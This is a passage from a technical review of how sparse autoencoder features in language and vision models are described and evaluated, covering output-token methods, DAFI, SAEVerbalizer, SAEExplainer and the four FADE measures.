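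Combining the evidence helped most on Gemma's residual-stream features, where it raised both scores by about eight to ten points over the best single method. Giving the explainer model all the raw evidence usually worked better on the input test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output test. Joined descriptions are longer, so they are more likely to mention something in the steered text.

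The output test also favours descriptions made from output tokens. VocabProj lists words the feature promotes, and the judge's instructions are to look for words or themes from the description in text written with the feature amplified. Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 features found the same overall pattern, although VocabProj's advantage on the output side was smaller than expected.

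The input scores are not comparable across columns. If an SAE feature is inactive on all ten sentences, the averages tie at zero and the description fails. A neuron is usually active to some degree on any text, so even a useless description can pass about half the time. This may partly explain why neurons scored so much higher.

### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct (input-based) and VocabProj (output-based) descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-based description was a broader version of the input-based one. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

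*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Its system, DAFI, uses a language model to test and revise descriptions of a feature's input side, its output side and the link between them. Among 215 Gemma features with well-supported descriptions of both sides, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. One feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", which have no apparent connection to it.

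The percentage depends on how strictly "different" is defined. DAFI's examples of different meanings include a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading", which many people would call one subject. Only about 7% of the features had no established connection between what they respond to and what they promote. For most features, then, the input description would give a reader the right general subject but not the particular words the feature promotes.

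DAFI also scored 66.7% on its own output measure, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. But DAFI could revise each description for up to ten rounds using that measure, and it used more than 150 times as many language-model tokens per feature.

The difference between the input patterns a feature captures and its effect on the output matters most for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, one for how well it captures patterns in the input and one for how clearly it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

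Output tokens can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which no text in a standard dataset had activated, and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its output tokens and descriptions. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. A comparison with the same number of random tokens would show how much the output evidence contributed.

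### SAEVerbalizer: putting a direction into words

VocabProj and TokenChange still need a second model to interpret a list of tokens. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. The model receives the same prompt every time, ending with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, the software adds the direction $v$ to the vectors of the last four prompt tokens:

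$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of those four vectors, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical one. The later layers then produce a description of up to 15 tokens. Training changes only these later layers, so the direction keeps its original meaning where it is added.

The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online library of features, where language models had written them from each feature's top-activating texts. Many were poor. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top texts for 155 of them. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate description, or 11.5% of the whole sample. They therefore used another language model to select features with a consistent pattern and a specific, well-supported description, which left 12,000 to 48,000 training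 examples for each SAE.

The table shows how often the largest version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia on features it had not seen in training. The last two columns include only features that passed a stricter selection. "Early features" come from the start of the SAE's dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritises.

| Training examples | Features that passed the usual selection | Early features, stricter selection | All parts of the dictionary, stricter selection |
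|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

The large gain from 1,500 examples suggests that the model could already extract much of a direction's meaning and mainly had to learn how to express it. Results were worse in later layers, where fewer layers remain to process the direction. They were also worse with smaller models, and agreement on the first set of features was at most 19.6% for a model with one billion parameters.

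Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once, one for "love and enthusiasm" and one for "coffee and its contexts", and the model produced "love of coffee". It had to combine the two meanings, so it was not simply repeating a memorised description, but this is one of a few selected examples.

In some cases, SAEVerbalizer's description was better than Neuronpedia's. One feature always activated most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia described it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and SAEVerbalizer as "forever". Another feature responded to "gu" at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". SAEVerbalizer called this the "gu- prefix", but Neuronpedia's "Gu followed by letters or syllables" already described the same pattern.

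The main score can't detect an improvement like "forever", because it measures only agreement with the older description. The judge is also lenient, since it accepts a description that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it. Giving the judge SAEVerbalizer's descriptions of other features would show how often it accepts a wrong one.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The score also leaves out the features that failed the selection, which may be most of an SAE's dictionary. SAEVerbalizer will still produce a fluent phrase for these features, and a user can't tell from the phrase whether it is right.

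SAEVerbalizer doesn't solve the original problem of describing outputs either. It takes the decoder direction as input, which determines what the feature adds, but its training examples mostly describe what activates features. For the bidding feature, training would reward the description "bidding and competition" even if the direction pointed to "war".

### Checking descriptions against the feature

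In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a very similar system that checks descriptions against the feature itself. They also trained a model on Neuronpedia's descriptions, then had it write several candidate descriptions for each new feature. Another language model wrote texts from each candidate, and the software measured the feature's highest activation on them. Further training taught the model to prefer candidates whose texts activated the feature strongly over plausible ones whose texts didn't.

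GPT-5 described one Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that description gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer described the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written from this description gave an activation of 12.44, about four times the feature's highest recorded activation.

He and colleagues used the input and output tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed. The table averages their results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

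| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, through Neuronpedia | 81.7% | 63.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 80.8% | 71.7% |

SAEExplainer matched GPT-5 on inputs and did better on outputs, but its feedback came only from inputs. In a separate experiment on Llama, the first round of feedback raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. In Gemma's later layers, SAEExplainer's input score stayed above 80% while its output score fell to its lowest level. Adding an output test to the feedback would be an obvious next step.

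A model can also turn a direction into example texts, which another model then uses to write a description. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), texts written this way failed to activate 11% of the SAE features tested, and descriptions based on them were worse than those based on real text.

### FADE: four ways a description can fail

No single test catches every bad description, so Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

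- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts from the description, and the software checks whether they activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model labels real texts by whether they contain the described concept, and the software checks whether those that do have higher activations.
- **Purity:** using the same labels, the software checks how far the strongest activations are limited to the concept.
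- **Faithfulness:** the software changes the feature's activation and measures how much more often the model writes about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1|$, a rescaling of the AUC that PRISM uses, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Purity is the average precision, which penalises unrelated texts near the top of the ranking much more heavily than responsiveness does. Suppose four of 104 texts contain the concept, and they rank first, third, fifth and seventh by activation. They rank above the other texts in 394 of 400 pairwise comparisons, an AUC of 0.985, so responsiveness is 0.97. Purity is only 0.71, the average of the proportions of concept texts among the top one, three, five and seven texts (1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7). A feature with a second meaning could produce this pattern.

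Faithfulness compares the best result with the result when the feature is off:

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share of texts about the concept when the activation is zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength tried. If amplification raises the share from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.2.

Comparing the measures helps show why a description is bad. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't contain the expression, but responsiveness and purity were high. Another description captured a feature's main meaning but had low purity, because the feature also responded to unrelated things. A third description was too broad, which lowered responsiveness and purity.

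Imprecise wording was a particular problem for SAE features. On Gemma 2 2B, their descriptions had higher average purity than those of neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). When Puri and colleagues used an SAE with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, clarity fell to 0.46. They suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

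They also compared descriptions based on output tokens with descriptions based on top-activating texts:

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Output tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Top-activating texts, improved prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

This supports the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that output tokens are better for describing effects and worse for describing causes. The "improved" method has a built-in advantage because Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine its prompts. Even the best faithfulness score was low. That may reflect poor descriptions or features with little effect, but the measure also misses features that suppress a concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't check whether the steered text still makes sense.

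### Features without a vocabulary

All these methods describe features in words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their method can describe only what the model's tokens can express, and may struggle with features that track a token's position in the text. For example, if a feature marks the fifth token of every passage, its output list may contain nothing that suggests "fifth". SAEVerbalizer can use whole phrases, but it was trained on features that already had a clear verbal description. That selection removed most of the features that would test whether it can describe any other kind.

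The problem is more basic in vision models, where vocabulary projection has no direct equivalent. A researcher could project an image classifier's feature onto the class outputs, but ImageNet has no class for a feature such as "curve at 20 degrees". DINOv3 outputs a set of vectors, so it has no class names to project onto. CLIP can compare its final image vector with text, but features in earlier layers aren't in the space that images and text share, and the words would have the same limits as other verbal descriptions of visual features.

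Work on the causes of vision features therefore doesn't fill the gap. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) traces a feature's activation back to the parts of the image that caused it. One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active at a patch of background floor, but the cause was a group of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Finding the cause corrects a misleading heatmap, but it explains only what activates the feature.

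TokenChange is easier to adapt because it only requires changing a feature and measuring the result. In a classifier, the result could be the change in every class score, and in an image generator it could be the change in the picture. For DINOv3, a researcher could amplify a feature while the model processes a photograph, then look for other photographs whose normal output vectors are closest to the altered one. These photographs could show an effect that has no name.
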